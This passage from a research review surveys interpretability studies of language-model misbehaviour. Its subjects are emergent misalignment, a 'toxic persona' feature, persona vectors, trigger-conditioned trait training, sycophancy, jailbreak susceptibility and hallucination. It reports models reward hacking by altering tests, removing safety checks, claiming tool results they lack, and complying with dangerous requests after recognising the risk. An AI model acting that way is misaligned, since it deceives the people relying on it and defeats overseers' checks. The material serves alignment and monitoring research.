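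Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and that the sycophantic responses averaged (6, 5) and the others (3, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new response with the activation (4, 3) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. The sycophantic responses average 7.6 on this scale and the others 2.6, so the new response falls near the middle. The score is a dimensional measure, and once the direction is known, nobody has to decide whether a given response counts as sycophantic.

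Subtracting the averages removes whatever the two sets of responses have in common, such as their topics, but keeps every difference between them. If the sycophantic responses are also longer and more cheerful, the direction will partly measure length and cheerfulness.

### Splitting activations into features

To use this method, a researcher must already have a trait in mind. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need one. It is a second neural network that describes each activation as a sum of features:

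activation ≈ strength 1 × direction 1 + strength 2 × direction 2 + …

Training adjusts the directions until the sums closely match real activations, but allows only a few strengths to be above zero at a time. This limit encourages each feature to stand for something recognisable. A sarcastic remark about a contract might activate one feature for sarcasm and another for legal language. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most, and their interpretation may be wrong.

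### Why researchers intervene

A feature that is more active in misaligned models may not cause their misbehaviour. It may only respond to the rude wording of their answers. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the two-number example, adding twice the sycophancy direction moves the activation from (4, 3) to (5.2, 4.6) and raises its score from 4.8 to 6.8. If the model then flatters the user more, the direction affects flattery and is not just a by-product of it.

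Adding a direction shows that it can produce a behaviour. Removing it from a misaligned model tests whether the misbehaviour depends on it. A researcher can also replace the output of one component with that of the same component in the original model, leaving everything else unchanged. Any large change can damage a model, so a good experiment also includes a random change of similar size for comparison and a check that the answers remain coherent.

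### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

Most of the evidence comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and the model began to praise dictators. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

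Nadaf distinguishes two explanations for why harmful training on a narrow task changes unrelated behaviour. The model may already represent what kind of character is speaking, so that harmful examples shift it towards a bad character and change all its answers. Alternatively, the training may disturb many directions that also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Only the first explanation involves a shared cause that exists before the harmful training.

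### OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such a representation in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers in nine areas, including health, law, car maintenance and code. They then ran the original and the copies on the same 44 prompts.

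They calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen after the harmful training. They took about 1,000 features with large rises, steered GPT-4o with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The strongest of the ten features responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The feature also responds to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model for giving bad advice, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned such characters, including DAN from the well-known jailbreak.

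The rise in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the sound ones in the areas tested. This is limited evidence, because the researchers had selected the feature partly for its rise in nine of the misaligned models. Nine misaligned and nine sound models can be ranked in 48,620 orders if only their group matters. Among 2.1 million features that varied at random, about 43 would therefore rise more in every misaligned model than in any sound one by chance, though the steering results are much harder to explain that way.

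The feature doesn't cause every kind of failure. Steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not give more false answers, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase false answers. Copies of the model trained on obviously wrong advice activated different features from copies trained on subtly wrong advice, and misbehaved in different ways. No copy's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature.

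The feature also helped to reveal a case of equifinality, in which different causes produce the same outcome. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, some copies gave responses that counted as misaligned, whether the training answers were good or bad. The toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive in these copies. They had become slightly incoherent, and some of their garbled answers happened to be nasty. The misalignment score alone would have grouped them with the models trained on bad advice, although a separate incoherence score also distinguished them.

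### Does the warning come before the behaviour?

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad training answers in different proportions. When 5% of the answers were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

Whether a test finds any misaligned answers depends partly on its size. If a model gives one misaligned answer in every 1,000, and a tester collects ten answers to each of 44 prompts, there is a 64% chance that none of the 440 answers will be misaligned. A feature's activation does not have this detection limit, so it can change while failures are still too rare to appear in the test.

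A finer behavioural score could also avoid the floor. Nadaf, for example, compares the probabilities that a model assigns to a prepared misaligned answer and a prepared sound one. This requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations. To show that looking inside the model is necessary, researchers would have to compare the feature with a score like this, not only with a count of bad answers. The 5% result is also more a warning about the data than about the model. It indicated what a larger share of bad answers in the data would do, but nobody showed that the 5% models themselves misbehaved.

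Reward hacking, a case closer to real training, means earning a high score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests that check a model's code. Wang and colleagues studied a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to do this during reinforcement learning and cheated about 80% of the time by the end. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial examples of similar cheating. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a copy trained on honest solutions.

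Other behavioural tests did show misbehaviour. Both cheating models were more likely to claim results from tools they didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended. An auditor with these three tests would have found the problem without measuring any activations. The internal evidence comes only from GPT-4o, the less realistic of the two cases.

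In a preliminary search inside the cheating GPT-4o, the researchers found two more features, which they interpreted as deception and descriptions of crimes. Adding either one to the original model raised its scores on all three tests. Adding the toxic persona feature raised its scores on two tests, but not on the one for false claims about tools. So the deception feature may be a better candidate for a shared cause of these three failures than the toxic persona feature, which gave the warning.

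Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured the timing directly. They found activation directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility (accepting human correction). They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Every ten training steps, they ran each model on 115 neutral prompts, measured how far its activations had moved along these seven directions, and used this to predict its rate of misaligned answers. They counted a model as dangerous once its actual rate exceeded 6%.

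In 24 training runs that became dangerous, the internal monitor raised the alarm four times before the rate of misaligned answers crossed 6%, 16 times at the same checkpoint, and four times afterwards. It usually gave no advance warning, partly because the researchers had fitted it to the rate of misaligned answers, so even a perfect monitor would cross 6% at the same moment as the behaviour. The activations could still contain an earlier signal. The monitor is cheaper to run than grading answers because the model only has to read prompts and no judge is needed, but setting it up still requires training runs with graded answers.

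Nghiem and colleagues also compared several internal measures on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous, from datasets they had not used to fit the monitor.

| Measure | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms among safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, linear regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" direction alone, linear regression | 3.7% | 25.5% |
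| Sparse autoencoder with 256 features, linear regression | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Overall size of the change in activations, random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |

A random forest combines many decision trees, so it can pick up interactions between traits. The seven traits did extremely well with this method, while seven random directions did badly, missing 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints. With linear regression, the seven traits ranked checkpoints no better overall than the single "evil" direction. The small autoencoder's poor result is weak evidence about OpenAI's, which had thousands of times as many features. The checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent.

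### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination

Anthropic's researchers found persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Steering the models with these vectors produced unethical suggestions, flattery and invented facts, respectively. Activations measured before a model began its answer also predicted how it would behave.

The vectors could also predict the effect of training data before training. The researchers measured how much further along a vector the answers in a dataset lay than the model's own answers. From real conversations between users and chatbots, they picked the examples with the highest and lowest values for each trait. Models trained on the high examples showed more of the trait than models trained on random ones, and models trained on the low examples usually showed less.

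This still worked after a language model had filtered out examples that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples also looked harmless to people. For instance, requests for romantic role-play activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions encouraged hallucination. The internal measure detected what a behavioural judge had missed, in realistic data and before the model had changed. This is stronger support for looking inside models than the 5% experiment.

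Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. These three failures might have come from one internal change or from three separate ones.

The choice depends partly on whether each vector predicts its own trait better than the other vectors do. If training usually raises all three traits together, the evil vector may predict sycophancy almost as well as the sycophancy vector does. Data with high sycophancy values produced the most sycophancy, but this doesn't settle the question, because the same data might also have had high values for evil. A proper test would use all three vectors to predict all three traits and check whether the matching pairs had the highest correlations.

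Nghiem and colleagues advise reading the scores from their seven directions together, rather than treating each as a clean measure of the trait it is named after. The directions were correlated with one another, and the traits that mattered most for detecting misalignment differed from model to model. The median correlation between two models' rankings of the traits was only 0.04.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that the shared cause is the model's "character", a lasting disposition that affects its answers on every subject. They had a model write evil, sycophantic or hallucinatory answers to questions on health, careers or car maintenance, then trained other models on those answers. Models trained on one subject also showed the trait on the others. Training on the evil answers hardly changed general knowledge scores, so lost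 capability is an unlikely explanation.

But every training answer displayed the trait, so it is not very surprising that the models learned it. Su and colleagues ran a more telling experiment, in which they trained models on 500 bad answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 good answers to prompts without it. The models showed the trait after the trigger and behaved almost normally otherwise. A behavioural test without the trigger would have missed the trait.

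### Do different fine-tunes share machinery?

If emergent misalignment has one cause, models trained on different bad examples should change internally in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found an activation direction by comparing one fine-tuned model's aligned and misaligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other fine-tuned models made them more aligned. A direction from one fine-tuned model would be unlikely to work on the others unless they had something in common. Soligo and colleagues also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

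In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components shared by three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. The fine-tunes were trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The researchers focused on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They copied each head's output, one at a time, from a fine-tune into the original model and measured how far this pushed the original towards misalignment.

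The researchers ranked 368 heads in each fine-tune, and the same three heads were in the top five every time. If the top fives were picked at random, even one head would appear in all of them less than once in a thousand attempts, although heads close to the layer the researchers measured may have had an advantage. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each fine-tune's top five heads with the original model's outputs.

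Nadaf used a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, to test whether the shared mechanism exists before the harmful training. The model reads the same response twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the speaker as careful. Because the response is identical, its length and topic can't explain any difference in the activations. Nadaf found a subspace (a small set of directions) in each of four areas, including code and sports. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning.

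The table gives the share of answers judged misaligned. The two studies used different questions and judges, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Experiment | No intervention | Target removed or replaced | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haseeb and Tahir, medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
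| Nadaf, subspace removed during training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

Haseeb and Tahir collected 144 answers per condition, 16 for each of only nine prompts, and compared each set of heads with ten random sets from the same layers. The chosen heads reduced misalignment more than any random set. They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. On average, this restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers, so the heads' outputs seem partly interchangeable between fine-tunes.

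The random heads may not have been a fair comparison, because the researchers didn't match them to the identified heads by how much training had changed each one. Replacing a heavily changed head is likely to undo more of the training, whatever the head does. All the response pairs used to find the heads came from the medical fine-tune, and there was only one training run per dataset.

In Nadaf's experiment, the removal may have prevented the models from learning the narrow behaviour at all, which would leave them nothing to generalise. The models stopped giving the bad advice they were trained to give, and their score for doing so fell from 0.902 to zero. That score used the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it can't show whether the removal blocked the learning itself or only its generalisation. Nadaf's random subspaces had the same number of directions as the real one, but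 the real one may have carried much more of the model's activity.

Adding the subspace avoids this problem. When Nadaf added it to the original model, which had no harmful training, misalignment rose from zero to 45.4% as the dose increased, and at least 98% of answers remained coherent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. The subspace can therefore produce broad misalignment, but other mechanisms may also produce it in a trained model.

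Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through assistant training, so the experiment can't show where it came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took persona directions from early in pretraining, when a model is still learning to predict ordinary text, and found that they could still steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B. Some persona directions therefore exist long before anyone trains the model to be helpful or harmful.

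Similar directions of change are weaker evidence of a shared cause than these interventions. Nghiem and colleagues found that one component explained 78.6% of the variation in how fine-tuning moved models along the seven traits. However, in the Llama and Gemma models, training on harmless maths problems moved activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The component therefore partly reflects fine-tuning in general, and some of what different fine-tunes share may be unrelated to misalignment.

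### How fragile is the effect?

Small models don't always reproduce the original finding. Su and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on OpenAI's incorrect advice and got almost no misalignment, although similar data had a large effect on GPT-4o. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same kind of code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. Earlier results showed the opposite pattern, which had suggested that models respond to the intention behind the code.

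In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers found that emergent misalignment was very sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. They also tracked internal signals of how training changed the model's weights, which did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. They suspect that some apparent misalignment comes from quirks of the datasets and tests. The internal signals they tracked were different from persona features, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, but it shows that an internal measurement is not automatically more reliable than a behavioural one.

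These doubts apply more to the claim that ordinary models fail for the same reason as corrupted ones than to steering experiments, which compare the same model with and without the change. A feature that makes a sound model overtly malicious may have little to do with why a well-trained assistant tells users what they want to hear.

### A separate route through refusal

Two failures caused by the same dataset can have different mechanisms inside the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama and Qwen models before and after fine-tuning, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features from both versions of a model at once. The models were fine-tuned on medicine, finance and extreme sports, the same three subjects that Haseeb and Tahir used.

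The researchers consistently found two important features. One behaved much like OpenAI's toxic persona, producing misaligned answers when they added it to an aligned model. The other controlled refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones, including jailbreak prompts. As a check, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama and no feature stood out, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

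The refusal feature produces the same trade-off as the "refusal strictness" factor in benchmark scores, so the internal mechanism and the behavioural factor appear to match, though nobody has measured both in the same set of models. The finding also means that harmful fine-tuning could raise jailbreak rates and malicious advice together through separate mechanisms, with the training data as their common cause. A developer who suppressed only the toxic persona feature might leave the model just as easy to jailbreak.

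### Directions that change their meaning

A direction is useful as a measure only if it means the same thing each time. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this in Gemma 3 27B, a larger model than most of the fine-tuning experiments used. They found a direction that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. After they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

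Those directions might have measured which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore built a new factuality direction that still worked on opposite day, and tested it in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it came to describe itself as a god. The direction kept working for basic science questions but reversed for questions related to the conversation, even when the researchers replayed a script the model had not written. A hallucination detector based on this direction would be least reliable in conversations where a model drifts into fantasy.

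*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in preferences. The researchers offered models pairs of tasks, recorded the models' choices, and found a direction that predicted them. In Gemma-3-27B's usual assistant role, harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. After a prompt told the model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored 1.15 points higher than harmless ones. The direction seems to represent what the current character prefers rather than a fixed quality such as harmfulness.

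Steering confirmed this. Adding the direction made the evil character more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the ordinary assistant was. The same mechanism can therefore support good or bad behaviour depending on the character, and a high score means little unless the researcher knows which character is active.

The direction sometimes failed to transfer. It worked across characters that Gilg and colleagues created with prompts, and across some that others had created by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. But transfer was close to zero both ways between the ordinary Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. Nghiem and colleagues had a related problem with models that were already misaligned at the start of training. A monitor fitted to runs that began with aligned models failed to detect these models, and refitting it did not restore comparable accuracy.

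## When does testing each failure separately work better?

Separate tests work better when one label covers several mechanisms, when a failure depends on the particular model or situation, and when someone has to make a decision about a single severe harm. The evidence for the first two cases also counts against existing category benchmarks, because the most useful tests are often narrower than categories such as "sycophancy" or "hallucination".

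### Agreement and flattery

Many benchmarks give sycophancy a single score, as if it were one tendency. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) looks inside several models to check whether it is. The paper compares two kinds of sycophancy with genuine agreement, in which the user's claim is true. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, and in sycophantic praise, it flatters the user. A model that says 18 − 12 is 5 because the user thinks so shows sycophantic agreement. If it also calls the user brilliant, it shows sycophantic praise as well.

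The researchers built nine datasets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 examples each. One contained arithmetic problems, and the others contained simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied separately whether the user was right and whether the response contained praise. The users introduced themselves as professors, so praise for a simple subtraction was clearly excessive. To rule out ignorance as an explanation for false answers, the researchers kept only questions the model could reliably answer. When asked neutrally, it had to answer correctly in at least 40 of 50 attempts and assign the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of any other.

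The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour at every layer by subtracting average activations. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction (0.99). Their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both stayed below 0.2 at every layer. Four other models showed the same pattern.

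The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table gives the change in percentage points, averaged across layers. The side effect is the change in whichever of the other two behaviours moved more.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
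| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

These figures are stronger evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. Before steering, the models agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so a single direction for "agree with the user" could produce the same results. Pushing it up would mostly increase sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and pushing it down would mostly reduce genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

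A harder set of questions from an outside benchmark largely avoids this problem. Without steering, Qwen3-30B endorsed the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers and agreed with a true claim in 6.2%. Steering towards sycophantic agreement raised sycophantic agreement by 2.9 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.1. Steering towards genuine agreement raised genuine agreement by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. Each kind of steering still mainly affected the behaviour it targeted, but the effects were small and required eight times the steering strength.

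The evidence on praise is more artificial, because the researchers measured praise by making the model complete the phrase "you are" and classifying the adjective. They had no benchmark of flattery in natural conversation.

The study also explains why Anthropic could steer sycophancy with one persona vector. A direction computed from a mixture of flattering and agreeing responses overlaps with the directions for both, so adding it increases both behaviours. Being able to steer a behaviour with one vector therefore doesn't show that a single mechanism produces it.

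### How finely should sycophancy be divided?

Later work divides sycophancy further, with less certain results. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, instructed Gemma-2-9B to agree with users out of warmth, to win their approval, or to avoid conflict, and ran each version on the same 948 situations. A language model that saw only the text of the responses identified which of five conditions had produced them 57.8% of the time. The activations separated the three versions perfectly.

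That is not very surprising, because the model had read a different instruction in each case. When the researchers removed the instructions and let the situations create the pressure, they could still identify the type from the activations with 96.7% accuracy. But the situations now differed in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the activations may have reflected those differences.

The three types also shared a main direction, differed only in smaller components, and used mostly the same attention heads. Removing the directions found for one type had less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. A broad measure along the main direction would probably detect all three, so this study is much weaker evidence for testing them separately than the study on praise.

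*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found similarly mixed evidence in people's ratings of chatbots. Three factors described the ratings significantly better than one did, but the ratings also showed evidence of a single overall construct.

Existing benchmarks disagree more sharply. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that SycEval ranked Google's Gemini the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranked it the least. SycEval tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact. ELEPHANT (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures "social sycophancy", the excessive protection of a user's self-image, which includes going along with beliefs the user never states. The benchmarks may have tested different versions of Gemini, but a developer who looked at only one benchmark would reach the wrong conclusion about the behaviour the other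 measures.

Averaging a model's rates of repeating false claims and flattering users would hide which failure is more common. A model that repeats false claims in 50% of tests and flatters users in 10% has the same 30% average as a model with the figures reversed, but the two models need different fixes. Adding jailbreaks and hallucination to the score would hide the difference further.

*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for excessive praise alone. The test estimates how much praise the situation warrants and counts only the praise the model gives beyond that amount. The warranted amount depends on how good the user's contribution is compared with what one would expect from that user. For example, a child who solves 5 + 5 deserves more praise than a mathematics professor who does the same.

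When comparing a response that people had labelled excessive with one they had not, the test scored the excessive one higher 91.9% of the time. The figure was 70.0% for GPT-5.4 acting as a general judge and 76.3% for ELEPHANT's measures. Some of the test's advantage comes from fitting it to the researchers' own labels. Two experienced teachers who labelled responses independently agreed with the researchers only moderately (average kappa of 0.454).

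The narrow test also showed that flattery depends heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users excessively in 41.9% of responses about moral reasoning and 0.3% of those about chemistry. A flattery benchmark made up of chemistry questions would have detected almost none of this behaviour.

### The same training, different weaknesses

Some failures are specific to one model, so results from a closely related model are a poor guide to them. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) used 150 models with one billion parameters each. They came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset that differed in their random starting values and the order of the data. Each of the resulting 75 models then went through the same safety training in two separate runs, with the examples in a different order each time.

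Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, the researchers correlated how often the two models failed to refuse each prompt, then corrected the correlation for sampling noise.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

If a model's failure rate on a prompt is a sum of independent parts, the correlation between two models is the share of the variation between prompts that they have in common. Under that assumption, about 78% of the variation is common to all 150 models, because some jailbreaks are stronger than others. The pretraining run accounts for another 17%, the data for 3%, and the order of the safety training for 2%.

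In practice, that remainder affects which jailbreaks work best on a model. Of 91 types, the most effective one was the same for 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. The pattern of which jailbreaks succeeded was distinctive enough to identify a model's pretraining run among all 75 without error.

A developer couldn't have predicted these differences from the training plan. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice with the same starting values and data order. The two new models correlated with the original and with each other at only 0.844 on average, probably because of tiny differences in how the processors carried out the arithmetic.

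Shared causes affect how often a model fails more than they affect which prompts make it fail. The training data explained 49% of the differences in models' average failure rates, the training run 32%, and the order of safety training 19%. Even so, comparing two datasets using one model from each ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Testing several runs gives a much better estimate of the data's effect, but developers still need to test each model they release.

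The automated judge in this study often missed refusals. It put the average failure rate at 52.8%, which an audit corrected to 27.8%. The researchers' own labels for four models still showed a clear difference between runs, but it is unknown whether the difference is as large in much bigger models.

A failure can also depend on the language of the conversation. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measured how often models abandoned a correct answer under pressure. On one set of questions, a Qwen model did so 64% of the time in English and 10% in Japanese. A Llama model did so often in every language, and a GPT model rarely did so in any language.

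Qwen gave in less often in Japanese, even though Japanese was its weakest language. Part of this gap may arise because the test counts only questions that the model first answered correctly. In Japanese, these may have been mainly the easiest questions, on which the model was most confident. Whatever the cause, an English sycophancy score is a poor predictor of how this model treats Japanese users.

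### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model may comply with a dangerous request because it does not recognise the danger or because it recognises the danger and answers anyway. A jailbreak benchmark counts both as the same failure.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), found that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. At the end of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. A few tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

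Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Models steered along the harmfulness direction said that harmless requests could cause harm, while those steered along the refusal direction generally still said they couldn't.

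The internal harm signal can help detect harmful requests even when the model fails to refuse them. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's training, a detector based on this signal was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to spot unsafe requests. The signal also stayed largely unchanged after malicious fine-tuning taught the model to comply.

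In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals during three kinds of successful jailbreak. The first kind suppressed only the refusal signal, the second only the harm signal, and the third both. In the second kind, the model complied despite an active refusal signal, so the two signals don't fully determine what a model does. The harm signal also tended to return while the model wrote its answer, even if it had been absent when the model read the request.

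*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined responses to 2,000 prompts from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model first identified the risk and then justified answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. More than half of the models' justifications relied on adding a warning, and most of the others reinterpreted the request as innocent.

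The researchers used a language model to classify whether the written reasoning mentioned a risk, and written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces the answer. Still, the result suggests that teaching these models more about what is dangerous would prevent only a minority of their failures. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-32B on corrected versions of the faulty reasoning steps, its average failure rate on five safety tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, with almost no loss of reasoning ability.

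### Several ways to be wrong

Hallucination has equally varied causes. A model may lack a fact, present a guess without marking it as one, or give a false answer even though it has learned the true one.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separate these cases by rewording the question. If at least one rewording gets the right answer, the model has the knowledge but misapplied it, and they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If no rewording works, the researchers call the error a confabulation, unless the model expresses uncertainty, which they count as a wrong answer but not a hallucination.

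They applied this to wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on general-knowledge questions, with and without an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know".

| Type of wrong answer | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Inviting the model to express uncertainty removed most confabulations but no semantic illusions, which suggests that most confabulations were guesses the model would have withheld if given the option. This result probably overstates the benefit, because an error counts as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt in just one version of the question, and it may still have answered the others confidently.

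Different types of hallucination also respond to different remedies. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that look for signs of uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations. A developer who saw only the total hallucination rate might think a method had fixed confabulations, which come from ignorance, when it had mainly fixed semantic illusions, which come from careless use of knowledge.

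The types are not as distinct as they sound. For a typical question in the semantic-illusion group, the model answered only 13% to 17% of the rewordings correctly, and some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If a model with no knowledge guesses correctly 5% of the time, it has a 40% chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts, and a 79% chance in thirty. The test would then record knowledge that the model didn't have. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten rewordings and treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on missing knowledge, but lucky guesses could make the true figure higher.

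A model's confidence in a false answer doesn't show whether it knows the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a false answer with high certainty despite knowing the right one. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations by both certainty and knowledge. Sycophancy can also lead a model to state something it knows is false. The models that accepted 5 as the answer to 18 − 12 could do the subtraction.

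A model can mislead people without intending to deceive them. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes misleading behaviour from strategic deception, which serves a goal. For example, a model might overstate its confidence out of habit, or because doing so helps it achieve a goal. Giving it more facts wouldn't help in the second case, and a test that only compares answers with the truth couldn't distinguish the two.

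### Deciding about one severe harm

Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how likely a particular harm is, whatever its cause. An overall safety score is a poor substitute, even when it correlates well with that harm.

Suppose the overall score has a correlation of 0.59 with a model's tendency to help with biological weapons. The overall score then leaves about 65% of the variation in that tendency unexplained (1 − 0.59²). If both scores follow a normal distribution, a model that is one standard deviation safer than average overall still has a 23% chance of being worse than average on biological weapons. At two standard deviations, the chance is 7%. Getting it below 1% would take about 3.2 standard deviations, and hardly any model would be that much safer than average. Real models differ in this way too, as EMERGE's fine-tunes had different failures when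 their overall scores were identical.

Rare failures also require concentrated testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous help with weapons in one out of 1,000 attempts, and a tester can run 3,000 prompts. If the tester divides them equally among 30 kinds of failure, the 100 prompts about weapons have less than a 10% chance of producing a dangerous answer. If all 3,000 are about weapons, the chance is 95%. The broad plan would usually miss this failure, although it is better for mapping how failures vary together.

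An average also depends on how its designer weights each failure, and the weights are often equal. A large reduction in flattery could then offset a small increase in help with weapons, a tradeoff few people would accept.

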